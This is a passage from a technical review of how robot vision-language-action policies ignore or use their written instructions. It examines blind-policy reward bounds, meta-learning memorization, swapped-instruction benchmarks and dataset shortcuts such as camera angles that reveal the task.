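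High mutual information also doesn't show that a policy obeys its instruction. A robot that always fetches the wrong one of two blocks has the maximum mutual information, one bit, but never earns a reward. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) rewards agents for high mutual information to make them signal their goals to an observer, and an agent can do that with any gesture that varies with its goal.

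### Success without reading

Low conditional entropy guarantees that a blind policy can do well. It can guess the likeliest instruction for the scene and then act as a perfect reader would. The likeliest of a set of instructions with an entropy of $H$ bits has a probability of at least $2^{-H}$, and averaging over scenes gives

$$R_{\text{blind}} \ge 2^{-H(l\mid v)}$$

whenever a reader can always earn 1. To hold a blind policy to a reward of 0.1, designers need at least 3.3 bits of uncertainty per scene. This condition is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because a blind policy may not have to guess at all.

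The loophole in Baumli and colleagues' set-up is of this kind, because an agent that approaches the wrong object first loses only time. In a room with ten objects, each ten steps from the start and from the next object, a policy that walks from object to object will eventually reach the one it was told to find, and then the episode ends. The policy can do this without reading the instruction, because the judge compares each image with it.

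Only impatience makes this strategy worse than reading. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step it takes to arrive. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reader that goes straight to its target earns $0.99^{10}\approx0.90$. The blind policy is equally likely to succeed at any of the ten objects, so it earns

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}0.99^{10k}\approx0.60.$$

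In every row of the next table, the instruction has 3.3 bits of entropy given the scene, but the reward a policy gains by reading it ranges from 0 to 0.81.

| Rule | Blind policy | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at the first success, no discount | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Episode ends at the first success, discount 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The same, with a limit of 50 steps | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Episode ends at the first object reached, discount 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

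A general formula covers all these cases. Let $r(v,a,l)$ be the discounted reward for the course of action $a$ in scene $v$ under instruction $l$. A reader can choose the best action for each instruction, and a blind policy has to choose one action for all of them:

$$R_{\text{reader}}=\sum_v p(v)\sum_l p(l\mid v)\max_a r(v,a,l),\qquad R_{\text{blind}}=\sum_v p(v)\max_a\sum_l p(l\mid v)\,r(v,a,l).$$

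The two are equal only if every scene has a course of action that is best for every instruction that may come with it. Without a discount or a time limit, visiting all ten objects meets this condition, because the ten instructions have different targets but aren't mutually exclusive.

The rules of earlier experiments on language learning in simulated worlds closed this loophole. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), the agent sees two objects and one word, and the episode ends when it bumps into either object. If both objects are equally likely to be the right one, a policy that ignores the word succeeds half of the time. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), the agent gets a negative reward for picking any object other than the one described. If that penalty were as large as the reward and the ten-object episode continued after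 each mistake, a policy that visited every object would pick 4.5 wrong ones on average before the right one, and would score worse on average than a policy that stood still.

Another remedy is to make the agent declare that it has finished. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends giving navigation agents a "DONE" action and judging their position only when they take it, so that they can't succeed by stumbling on the goal. If training used this rule, a blind policy would have to pick one of the ten objects and stop there, with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

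### Memorized tasks

The danger that a model will ignore the input that specifies its task first became clear in meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. For each task, the model receives a few worked examples and then has to answer a new question. The examples play the part of the instruction, and the question plays the part of the scene. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, found that if a model can infer the task from the question alone, it may learn to answer without using the examples. They call this the memorization problem. In its complete form,

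$$I(\hat y;D\mid x,\theta)=0,$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $D$ the worked examples, $x$ the question and $\theta$ the parameters it has learned. This is the condition for an instruction-blind policy with the letters changed.

One of their tasks is to judge from a picture how far an object has turned from its standard position. Each object has its own standard position, and the worked examples are the only way to learn a new object's. But a network that trains on 50 objects can memorize all 50 standard positions, recognize the object in the picture and ignore the examples. It then does well in training but fails on any object it hasn't seen.

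Yin and colleagues demonstrated the problem most clearly with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In the usual test, the model sees one example of each of 20 characters, numbered from 1 to 20, and must give the number of a new drawing. The numbering changes from task to task, so the model has to use the examples. Yin and colleagues gave each of 1,200 training characters a permanent number. They then tested MAML, a standard method that adjusts the network to the examples before it answers. In training, the network reached 99.2% accuracy before any adjustment. On new characters it scored 7.8% after adjustment, where random guessing would score 5%. When they penalized the network for storing information about the tasks in its parameters, accuracy on new characters rose to 83.3%.

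Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve all of them without task-specific information. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) give a minimal example in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*. One task is to output 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and the other reverses these labels. The correct output for a picture of a dog therefore depends on which task the model is given.

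They also prove how much uncertainty such conflicts add. Let a random key $\epsilon$, independent of the data, change the correct answers $Y$ into new answers $Y'$, in such a way that the question $X$ and the new answer together determine both the key and the old answer. Then

$$H(Y'\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)+H(\epsilon),$$

so the model must get at least $H(\epsilon)$ bits from the worked examples to be as certain as it was before. The counterpart for a robot is to draw the instruction at random from $k$ mutually exclusive tasks in the same scene, which makes the text worth $\log_2 k$ bits. That is also all the policy has to get from the text. If ten instructions differ only in the object they name, and the ten names start with different letters, the first letter of the name is enough.

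Their experiments measure the effects of conflict and variety separately. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 categories, they first sorted the categories into fixed groups of five and gave each category a fixed number. MAML reached 30.2% accuracy on new categories. Changing only the order of the numbers within each group, which creates conflicts without new combinations of categories, raised this to 42.7%. Mixing the categories freely as well raised it to 46.0%, so most of the gain came from conflict. Two other methods match each picture to the most similar example, so the numbering can't affect them. They gained nothing from reordering and about five points from free mixing.

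### Tasks per scene and tasks in total

Whether a policy must read its instruction to earn reward therefore depends on the number of incompatible tasks per scene. It can do a thousand tasks without reading if each has its own scene, but it has to read quite a lot to do ten incompatible tasks that all occur in the same scenes. The total number of tasks may still influence what a policy learns, because training is more likely to produce some policies than others that earn the same reward.

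Xu and colleagues say that the blind policy is simpler because it has one fewer input, so training from random parameters tends towards it. Yin and colleagues assume instead that a model which memorizes its tasks is more complex, because it has to store all of them in its parameters. These claims are about different kinds of simplicity, and which kind matters more probably depends on the number of scenes. A policy can easily memorize what to do in ten kitchens, but memorizing it for a million takes a great deal of storage, and following the text might then be easier to learn even though the reward doesn't require it.

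The evidence doesn't show where this balance lies. The 1,200 characters in Yin and colleagues' experiment weren't enough to prevent memorization. But Rajendran and colleagues trained MAML on Omniglot with groups of five characters and fixed numbers, stopped training early, and got 98.1% on new characters, almost as high as with changing numbers. They think enough training data can prevent the problem. On Mini-ImageNet with fixed numbers, the random seed also affected the result. In one run, the model largely ignored the worked examples. In another that differed only in its seed, the model used them but still failed on new categories.

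Designers who want the reward to depend on reading the instruction have to create conflicts between tasks, which is sometimes impossible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history. Designers can't assign drugs to symptoms at random to make the system use the history. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) also describes mutual exclusivity as often difficult to guarantee. Conflicts are easier to create for robots, since a table with ten objects already allows many incompatible requests. Lian and colleagues recommend that robot data collectors prioritize such ambiguous scenes. Most existing robot data comes from operators who repeated one task in a fixed scene.

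## Evidence that robot policies ignore their instructions

Experiments from 2026 show that many trained robot policies largely ignore their instructions, as expected when most scenes in the training data come with a single task. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a pretrained vision-language model and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Success rates on the training tasks can't show whether a policy follows its instructions.

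### Blank, corrupted and swapped instructions

To tell the two apart, researchers blank the instruction, corrupt it, or swap it for another one.

Blanking can mean training a policy without any instructions. Its success rate estimates how much of a benchmark can be done without them, but not what an ordinary policy does with its instructions. Researchers can instead give an ordinary policy an empty instruction at test time. If it still succeeds, it didn't need the text. If it fails, the reason is unclear, because the policy may never have received an empty instruction in training, and the unfamiliar input may disrupt its movements. Corrupting the instruction by replacing some or all of its words with random ones leaves the same ambiguity.

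A swapped-instruction test keeps the scene fixed, asks for a different feasible task, and records which task the policy performs. *Language2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving models, runs each situation twice with the same map, traffic and random seed. The passenger might ask to turn left in one run and to go straight in the other. If no single manoeuvre satisfies both requests, a system that ignores the passenger can't pass both runs.

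The results depend heavily on the choice of test. The table below shows how the VLA π0.5 performed on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated scenes in which a robot arm puts a grocery item in a basket. In training, each scene always came with the same item to pick up. The blank-instruction figure comes from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Both groups measured 98.2% with the original instruction.

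| Instruction | Completes the usual task | Completes the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | – |
| Blank | 56.6% | – |
| Random nouns | 96.6% | – |
| Random sentence | 64.9% | – |
| Asks for another object in the scene | 69.5% | 11.5% |

π0.5 usually still does the original task when a sensible instruction asks for a different object. It does much worse when the instruction is blank or a random sentence, but probably because odd text disturbs it, not because it needs the instruction. The scene alone is enough for this task, since a policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time.

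Replacing an instruction's nouns with random ones can also leave too much of the instruction intact. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, π0.5 still succeeded 81.5% of the time with random nouns, but only 11.7% with a random sentence. Jiang and colleagues kept the verbs and prepositions, and their list of words to replace doesn't include "stove", so the remaining words could often identify the task.

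Blanking tests are older than VLAs. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) replaced the inputs of navigation agents with zeros. One agent had to follow a written route through photographs of real houses. In unfamiliar houses, it reached its destination 19.6% of the time with all its inputs, 16.6% without the instruction, and 22.1% without the images. Removing the instruction had a larger effect after the agent was trained with a method that let it explore more, lowering success in unfamiliar houses from 21.8% to 13.3%. In another task, the agent had to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave. Without the instruction, it succeeded in 35.6% of familiar rooms, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Thomason and colleagues recommended that researchers always report results with each input removed. *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of household tasks, did so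 and found that its tasks required both language and vision.

### Policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained the same VLA architecture with and without instructions and compared success rates. They used 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. The four LIBERO suites have ten tasks each.

| Benchmark | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
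| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal is close to the one in ten predicted for a blind policy, and other experiments give similar figures. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the instruction from a much smaller policy cut its success rate on this suite from 95.8% to 9.2%. When Fang and colleagues blanked the instruction at test time, π0.5 scored 10.2% and another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 10.0%.

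LIBERO-Goal also shows that policies do learn to use their instructions when the training data require it. Ten tasks in one scene were enough, although using an instruction to choose among ten familiar tasks takes little understanding of language.

Outside LIBERO-Goal, policies hardly need to read the instructions in LIBERO. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculated in *RoboFollow* that a LIBERO scene leaves an average of 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the task. If the 40 tasks are equally common, LIBERO-Goal alone contributes $\tfrac{10}{40}\log_2 10 \approx 0.83$ bits of this.

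Chen and colleagues tested their policy on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. When they removed the instruction, the policy's success rate rose from 75.8% to 78.5% in the standard scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in scenes with randomized appearance. They had also trained an extra output of the network to name the current task, and it was right more than 99% of the time with or without the instruction. They trained with only one random seed, so the small gain might not recur, but the experiment shows that the policy didn't need its instruction. Jiang and colleagues gave four other policies random sentences on the same benchmark, and all four got much worse. π0.5, for example, fell from 72.8% to 48.9% in the standard scenes. These drops are weak evidence that the policies needed their instructions, because strange text can also disrupt a policy that works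 without any.

More varied data seem to make the instruction more useful. Lian and colleagues also trained policies on two large collections of real-robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and tested them in a simulator that looked quite different. The policy trained without instructions had a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy trained with them, but it almost never succeeded in the simulator. Lian and colleagues treat this as their main evidence that policies learn a shortcut from vision to action. But the same architecture trained with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of trials, so it can't have learned only the shortcut used by the policy without instructions.

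### Asking for a different task

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test directly whether policies follow instructions. It pairs LIBERO's scene layouts with 50 new, feasible tasks. Some involve objects that were only background in training, and others require several steps or include objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers ran each task 50 times on policies already fine-tuned on LIBERO. They recorded how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction (the grounding rate), how often the robot completed the whole task (the success rate), and how often it did the scene's old task instead.

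| Policy | Touches new object | Completes new task | Touches old object | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

The results for π0 show again that a blanking test can be misleading. When given an instruction for a new task, π0 completed the old task more than four times as often as the new one. Yet blanking the instructions cut its average success on the original LIBERO tasks from 94.2% to 18.5%, which makes it seem to follow instructions closely.

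In the suite of tasks that target background objects, Fang and colleagues then removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in each scene and kept the new instructions the same. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Some of the extra contact may be accidental, since there were fewer objects left to touch. But a robot is unlikely to complete a task by accident, so the policies must have been able to do many of the tasks they had failed, and had failed them because they went for the familiar object instead.

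On a real robot arm, the policy ignored its instructions less consistently. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of most of the alternatives. In a scene with three identical cups, the main task was to pick up the middle one. The robot still reached for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one. But in a scene where it had been trained mostly to pick up a Coke can, it reached for the Sprite in all 10 trials when told to, and for the Fanta in 9 of 10. When told only to put an apple on a tray, it often added a banana as well, as in the main task it had been trained on.

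Jiang and colleagues used scenes from LIBERO-Object, where the instruction always has the form "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and changed only the name of the object. The newly named object was visible, reachable and present in the training data. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. Depending on the policy, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the new one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. In six real scenes, the two VLAs went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

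### Encoding the instruction without acting on it

A policy can fail a swapped-instruction test for three reasons. Its network may not encode the new instruction, the network may encode the instruction but the policy may not act on it, or the robot may lack the skill for the new task. These failures need different remedies, and the robot's behaviour alone often doesn't show which one occurred.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether information about the instruction was present inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the two VLAs in their study. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to identify the requested object. It was almost always right, even after the fine-tuning that left the robots reaching for the wrong object. This rules out a complete loss of the instruction, but the probe used activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, where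 it would be surprising if the object's name had disappeared. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a probe's success also doesn't show that the policy uses the information.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, tested this by intervening in the network of a world-action model called OpenWAM. Suppose that a scene contains a familiar object $B$ and another object $A$, and let $x_{j,i}$ be the network's representation of object $i$ when the instruction names object $j$. The researchers estimated the instruction's effect as

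$$I=\tfrac12\big[(x_{A,A}-x_{A,B})-(x_{B,A}-x_{B,B})\big].$$

Everything that is the same under both instructions cancels out, including the objects' appearance and the policy's tendency to go to $B$. At one layer of the network, the average instruction signal had a magnitude of 3.4, compared with 26.1 for the part that stayed the same.

Adding 32 times this signal to the representation of the requested object raised OpenWAM's success rate on a set of picking tasks from LIBERO-CF from 3.8% to 53.0%, and its grounding rate from 7.0% to 80.0%. The model was not retrained, so it must already have had the skill for many of these tasks, and its instruction signal must have been too weak to control the arm. However, the researchers gave the policy some help by choosing where in the image to strengthen the signal, which amounts to pointing at the object.

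A policy can also use its instruction and still not reach the right object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper when asked for a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the location of the scene's usual task, as a policy that ignored the instruction would. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else, because they had learned to use the instruction to recall a location.

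A policy like this will pass a swapped-instruction test if the requested object happens to be where it was in training, so a good test should also move the objects. The shortcut also makes Jiang and colleagues' result for π0.5 harder to interpret. If the old target was where the requested object had been in training, a policy that went to that remembered place would seem to have ignored the instruction.

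Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 uses its instruction in two conflicting ways. They swapped the requested object with another one, and by a strict count the policy reached the requested object in 29 of 200 trials. They then blocked the connections that carry the instruction directly to the part of the network that generates movements, leaving only the route through the image, and the policy reached the object in 64 trials. When they stopped the image part of the network from reading the instruction, the policy never reached the object. So the route through the image helps π0.5 find the object, while the direct route pulls the arm back to the remembered place.

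RoboFollow, Guo and colleagues' benchmark, shows that policies can depend on such shortcuts even when they need the instruction in training. It has 75 training tasks in six kinds of scene, and the scene alone leaves an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task. The researchers scored a policy's choice of object or action separately from its execution of the movement. On tasks about spatial relations, such as picking the object to the left of another, π0.5 scored 99.1% for its choices in layouts like those used in training but only 16.0% with an empty instruction, so it was clearly using the text. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction the same, its score fell to 45.5%, and π0's fell from 98.2% to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the policies treat an instruction as a label for a trained task and don't work out what it means in the current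 scene.

### Lacking the skill for the new task

Some failures have little to do with the instruction. On LIBERO-CF's background-object tasks, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials but completed the task in only 34.4%. On LIBERO-Goal, one version of Chen and colleagues' policy named the task correctly in its extra output every time but succeeded in only 37.0% of trials, apparently because its visual system didn't provide enough detail for the movements.

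It isn't always possible to tell whether a robot fails because it lacks a skill or because it ignores the instruction. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-world scenes, the robot had 20 demonstrations of stacking cups, and the researchers varied the number of demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket. With no basket demonstrations, the robot never put the cup in the basket in 10 trials. With one it succeeded twice, and with two it succeeded eight times. The basket demonstrations may have taught the robot the movement or weakened the link between the scene and stacking, and these success rates fit both explanations.

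### Imitation on a small number of tasks

The main limit of this evidence is that these policies learned by imitating demonstrations, often with fine-tuning on a few dozen tasks. Most of the swapped-instruction tests then asked for a new task in a scene that had been paired with only one task during fine-tuning. Nothing in that data required the policy to use the instruction, so its failure is roughly what the theory predicts. The tests don't show what a policy would do after training on thousands of instructions in overlapping scenes.

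Fine-tuning on a small dataset may also undo some of what a policy learned from broader training. In Jiang and colleagues' study, π0.5's internal representations of the instructions were grouped by requested object before fine-tuning. Afterwards, those in the middle layers were grouped mainly by scene. Fang and colleagues' real robot retained some ability to follow new instructions. It picked up a Rubik's Cube in 50% of trials and a basketball in 60%, though neither object appeared in the fine-tuning data. In four of its five failures with the cube, it did the wrong task. Guo and colleagues note that the developers of π0.7, a newer model, report that it follows instructions better when trained on more diverse data.

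A policy trained by imitation also never experiences the result of picking up the wrong object, because it learns only from recordings of a demonstrator doing the right task. In reinforcement learning, the policy would sometimes pick up the wrong object and receive no reward, which would push it to use the instruction. This still requires different instructions for the same scene and a judge that can tell the outcomes apart.

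## Which links between scene and task diversity breaks

The argument's second premise is that with enough tasks, no single cue predicts reward. Whether this is true depends on which tasks are paired with which scenes, since each new task may bring its own cue, such as a camera angle.

The largest robot datasets have this problem because they pool recordings that different laboratories made separately. One of them, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, counted 182,158 tasks in it, only 165 of which appear in more than one laboratory's collection. Most collections have fewer than ten tasks. A policy can therefore infer much about its task from the laboratory's table, camera and robot. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this data to put a spoon on a towel, a task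 from one collection. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different collection.

### Dilution and overlap

Xing and colleagues explain the problem with a model of two equally large sub-datasets. Let $u$ be the task, and let $v$ be something that shouldn't matter, such as the camera angle. Within each sub-dataset the two are independent, so the angle doesn't help anyone guess which of that sub-dataset's tasks the robot is doing. The link between them in the pooled data is their mutual information $I(u;v)$, which Xing and colleagues normalize by the two entropies:

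$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

This is 0 if the angle reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. They prove that if the sub-datasets have no tasks and no angles in common, then

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2),$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and angles inside the two sub-datasets. With a single task and a single angle in each, $C=0$ and the normalized information is 1. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely angles in each, every term is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the normalized information falls to 1/3.

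The proof shows that $I(u;v)$ is exactly one bit in both cases, because the angle always reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from. The link appears to shrink by two thirds only because extra variety increases the entropies in the denominator. By the same argument, $I(u;v)$ is $\log_2 m$ bits for $m$ equally large sub-datasets with nothing in common, so pooling 32 of them instead of two raises it from one bit to five.

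The normalized score also doesn't show whether a policy needs its instruction. The table adds the reward that a policy that can't see the instruction could earn from the angle alone, assuming that the tasks are mutually exclusive and nothing else in the scene indicates the task.

| Each sub-dataset contains | $\bar I$ | $I(u;v)$ | Blind policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one angle | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
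| One task, 16 angles | 1/3 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Four tasks, four angles | 1/3 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| The same four tasks in both, four different angles in each | 0 | 0 bits | 0.25 |

The second and third mixtures get the same score, but in the second the angle still completely determines the task. In the third, a policy has to read its instruction, though only to choose among the four tasks that go with the current angle. It is never trained on one sub-dataset's tasks from the other's angle, so it isn't penalized if it can't do them. The fourth mixture doesn't have this gap, because every task appears in both sub-datasets.

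Variety inside separate sub-datasets thus dilutes the link, and only overlap between them removes it. Xing and colleagues also give a bound for sub-datasets that do overlap:

$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-C_{\text{overlap}}}{C+4-C_{\text{overlap}}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{overlap}}$ runs from 0 to 4. For each of the two sub-datasets, it adds the share of episodes whose task also occurs in the other and the share whose angle does. With complete overlap, the bound is zero.

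However, the proof only works if the shared tasks and angles are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose both contain the same two tasks and the same two angles, but the first uses the mug task in 90% of its episodes and the left camera in 90%, while the second uses each in 10%. The overlap is complete, so the bound implies that the angle reveals nothing about the task. Yet someone who guesses "mug" whenever the view is from the left, and the other task otherwise, is right 82% of the time, and task and angle share 0.32 bits. To remove a link, designers need to match the proportions as well as create overlap, but using the same tasks in the same proportions is enough, even if the angles are all different.

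The safest design is a set of crossed tasks, in which the same scene appears with several instructions and the same instruction appears in several scenes.

### More camera angles

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO-Spatial, where a simulated arm puts a bowl on a plate and the ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and its own range of camera angles, and tested three policies on each sub-dataset's bowl positions from the other's camera angles. Diffusion Policy takes no instruction. The other two were MiniVLA, a small VLA they trained from scratch, and π0, which they fine-tuned.

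With little variety in the data, all three policies relied on the camera angle and never succeeded in the new combinations. They relied on it less when each sub-dataset covered a wider range of angles or when the two ranges were closer together, and with enough of either change they began to succeed. Adding bowl positions helped the two policies that take instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

So dilution helps in practice, even where the angle still provides a full bit of information. This is probably because two fixed views are easy to tell apart, whereas the boundary between two wide, neighbouring ranges is harder to learn. But the test doesn't show that the policies began to read the instructions, because Xing and colleagues had removed the second bowl from the scene, and a policy could succeed by looking for the remaining one.

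In another experiment, MiniVLA's success rate on new combinations of task and camera angle fell to zero when the training set for its ten tasks went from two angles in total to ten, one per task. By the number of angles alone, the second set would have seemed five times as diverse, but each angle identified its task. Ten equally common tasks have 3.3 bits of entropy. Knowing the angle gives all of those bits when each task has its own angle, but only one bit when two angles cover five tasks each.

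This can happen by accident in real data collection. In one Open X-Embodiment dataset, from Berkeley, people's activity in the room changed the background at about the same times as the task changed. Another, from Carnegie Mellon, consists of separate scenes with separate tasks. A third, Language Table, is less of a problem because only the lighting changes occasionally, and those changes aren't tied to the task.

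Designers can check for such links by training a classifier to name the task from the first image. Chen and colleagues added an output to their policy that does this. Without instructions, it was right only 8.6% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where guessing would give 10%. This check shows whether the task can be predicted from the scene, but not which feature of the scene is responsible.

### A third object seen from both cameras

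Xing and colleagues also tried to break a link between camera viewpoint and task with a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They then told the robot to move each bag while it used the other camera's view. People watched videos of the trials and gave each a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

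| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object removed the shortcut entirely, although the overlap was only partial. The tissue bag still appeared only on the left camera and the snack bag only on the right. If the four combinations of object and camera that occurred were equally common, the camera still carried half a bit of information about the task.

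Before the new demonstrations were added, a policy could identify the task from the camera view alone. Afterwards, a view from the left could go with either the tissue bag or the third object, so a policy that ignored its instruction would be right only half the time, unless something else in the scene distinguished the two tasks. The policy had to use the instruction under both cameras, and it also did so for combinations that had never occurred in training. This is encouraging for the proposal because designers can't film every task in every scene. However, the experiment is small, with three objects and ten trials per condition.

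Editing existing images creates overlap with less work. Xing and colleagues cut objects out of their recordings and pasted them into each other's scenes. This reduced the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 in a second real-world set-up, with a banana and a watermelon, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

### Adding tasks in other scenes

The third object worked because its demonstrations came from the same two viewpoints that had previously revealed the task. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that adding tasks in unrelated scenes doesn't have this effect. They ran swapped-instruction tests on LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene, and on LIBERO-Object, where the layout identifies the task.

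| Policy | Does the instructed task, LIBERO-Goal | Does the instructed task, LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on that suite alone | 97% | 0–1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 98% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% |

In the second row, a single network trained on 40 tasks followed almost every new instruction in one kind of scene and none in the other. It had learned to use instructions only in scenes where it needed them, which shows that a policy can use the scene to decide whether the instruction matters. Pooling the suites did not make the LIBERO-Object layouts less informative about the task, because none of the added tasks used those layouts.

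π0.5 behaves differently. On LIBERO-Object it did the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. It had kept some connection between instruction and action that OpenVLA-OFT had dropped, but not enough of one to act reliably when scene and instruction conflicted. In Jiang and colleagues' similar test, π0.5 favoured the old task much more strongly, so the exact balance seems to depend on the fine-tuning or the details of the test. In any case, the same uninformative instruction can lose all its influence under one training recipe and keep some under another.

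Even crossed tasks may help little if they make up a small part of the mixture. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, such as putting the bowl on the stove instead of the plate. They fine-tuned π0.5 on five of these and one standard task, and its success rate on the five rose from 0% to 28%. When they included all 40 standard tasks, the rate reached only 4%. Hou and Zhao call this dilution, meaning that the uncrossed data dilute the crossed data, which is a different sense from the one above.

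This could be the shrinking incentive that the theory predicts, since reading now mattered in a smaller share of episodes. A simpler explanation is that each new task got roughly a seventh as much practice in the larger mixture, because both runs had the same number of training steps. Hou and Zhao report success rates but not which task the robot did instead, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The rates are also imprecise, with only ten trials per task. In a second comparison, with 16 new tasks from three suites, adding the 40 standard tasks raised success from 6.2% to 27.5%. Most of that gain came on new tasks that resembled standard ones, and π0.5 had already scored 26.2% before this training.

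It also matters which features vary. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve π0.5 on simulated tasks of picking up household objects. In one series of runs they kept the object the same and added scenes, and in another they added objects with one scene each. Adding scenes helped most in new scenes, while adding objects helped most with new objects. Even 16 scenes hardly improved the policy on new objects, but adding objects also improved it in new scenes, probably because different objects need different grasps, while a new scene mostly looks different. They measured how often the robot lifted the right object but didn't test it with swapped instructions, so the results are evidence more about skill than about reading instructions. They suggest that varying one feature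 of the training tasks won't make up for holding another fixed.

### Which of two sufficient cues wins

When the scene and the instruction each identify the task, a policy can earn the same reward by using either. Other factors must determine which one it uses, and it isn't always the scene.

Xie and Alanwar tried to make a policy ignore its instruction by adding a visual cue. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal, the suite where policies normally need the instruction, and painted a coloured square into the corner of every training image from the main camera. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the image alone identified the task and, by the information bound, the instruction added nothing. They trained a control policy on the same demonstrations without the squares.

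The policy ignored the square. When the instruction conflicted with the square, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the control policy. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy did the task the square indicated 7 to 8% of the time, barely more than the control policy's 3 to 6%. Removing the square or changing its colour made almost no difference.

Xie and Alanwar attribute this to OpenVLA's earlier training, in which it had already learned to connect language with robot actions. It could therefore soon fit the demonstrations by using the text, which left little error from which to learn what the colours meant. They cite *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which proved a related result for a simplified kind of network that takes several types of input. When such a network trains on all of them jointly, the types compete,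 and the network learns to use only some of them.

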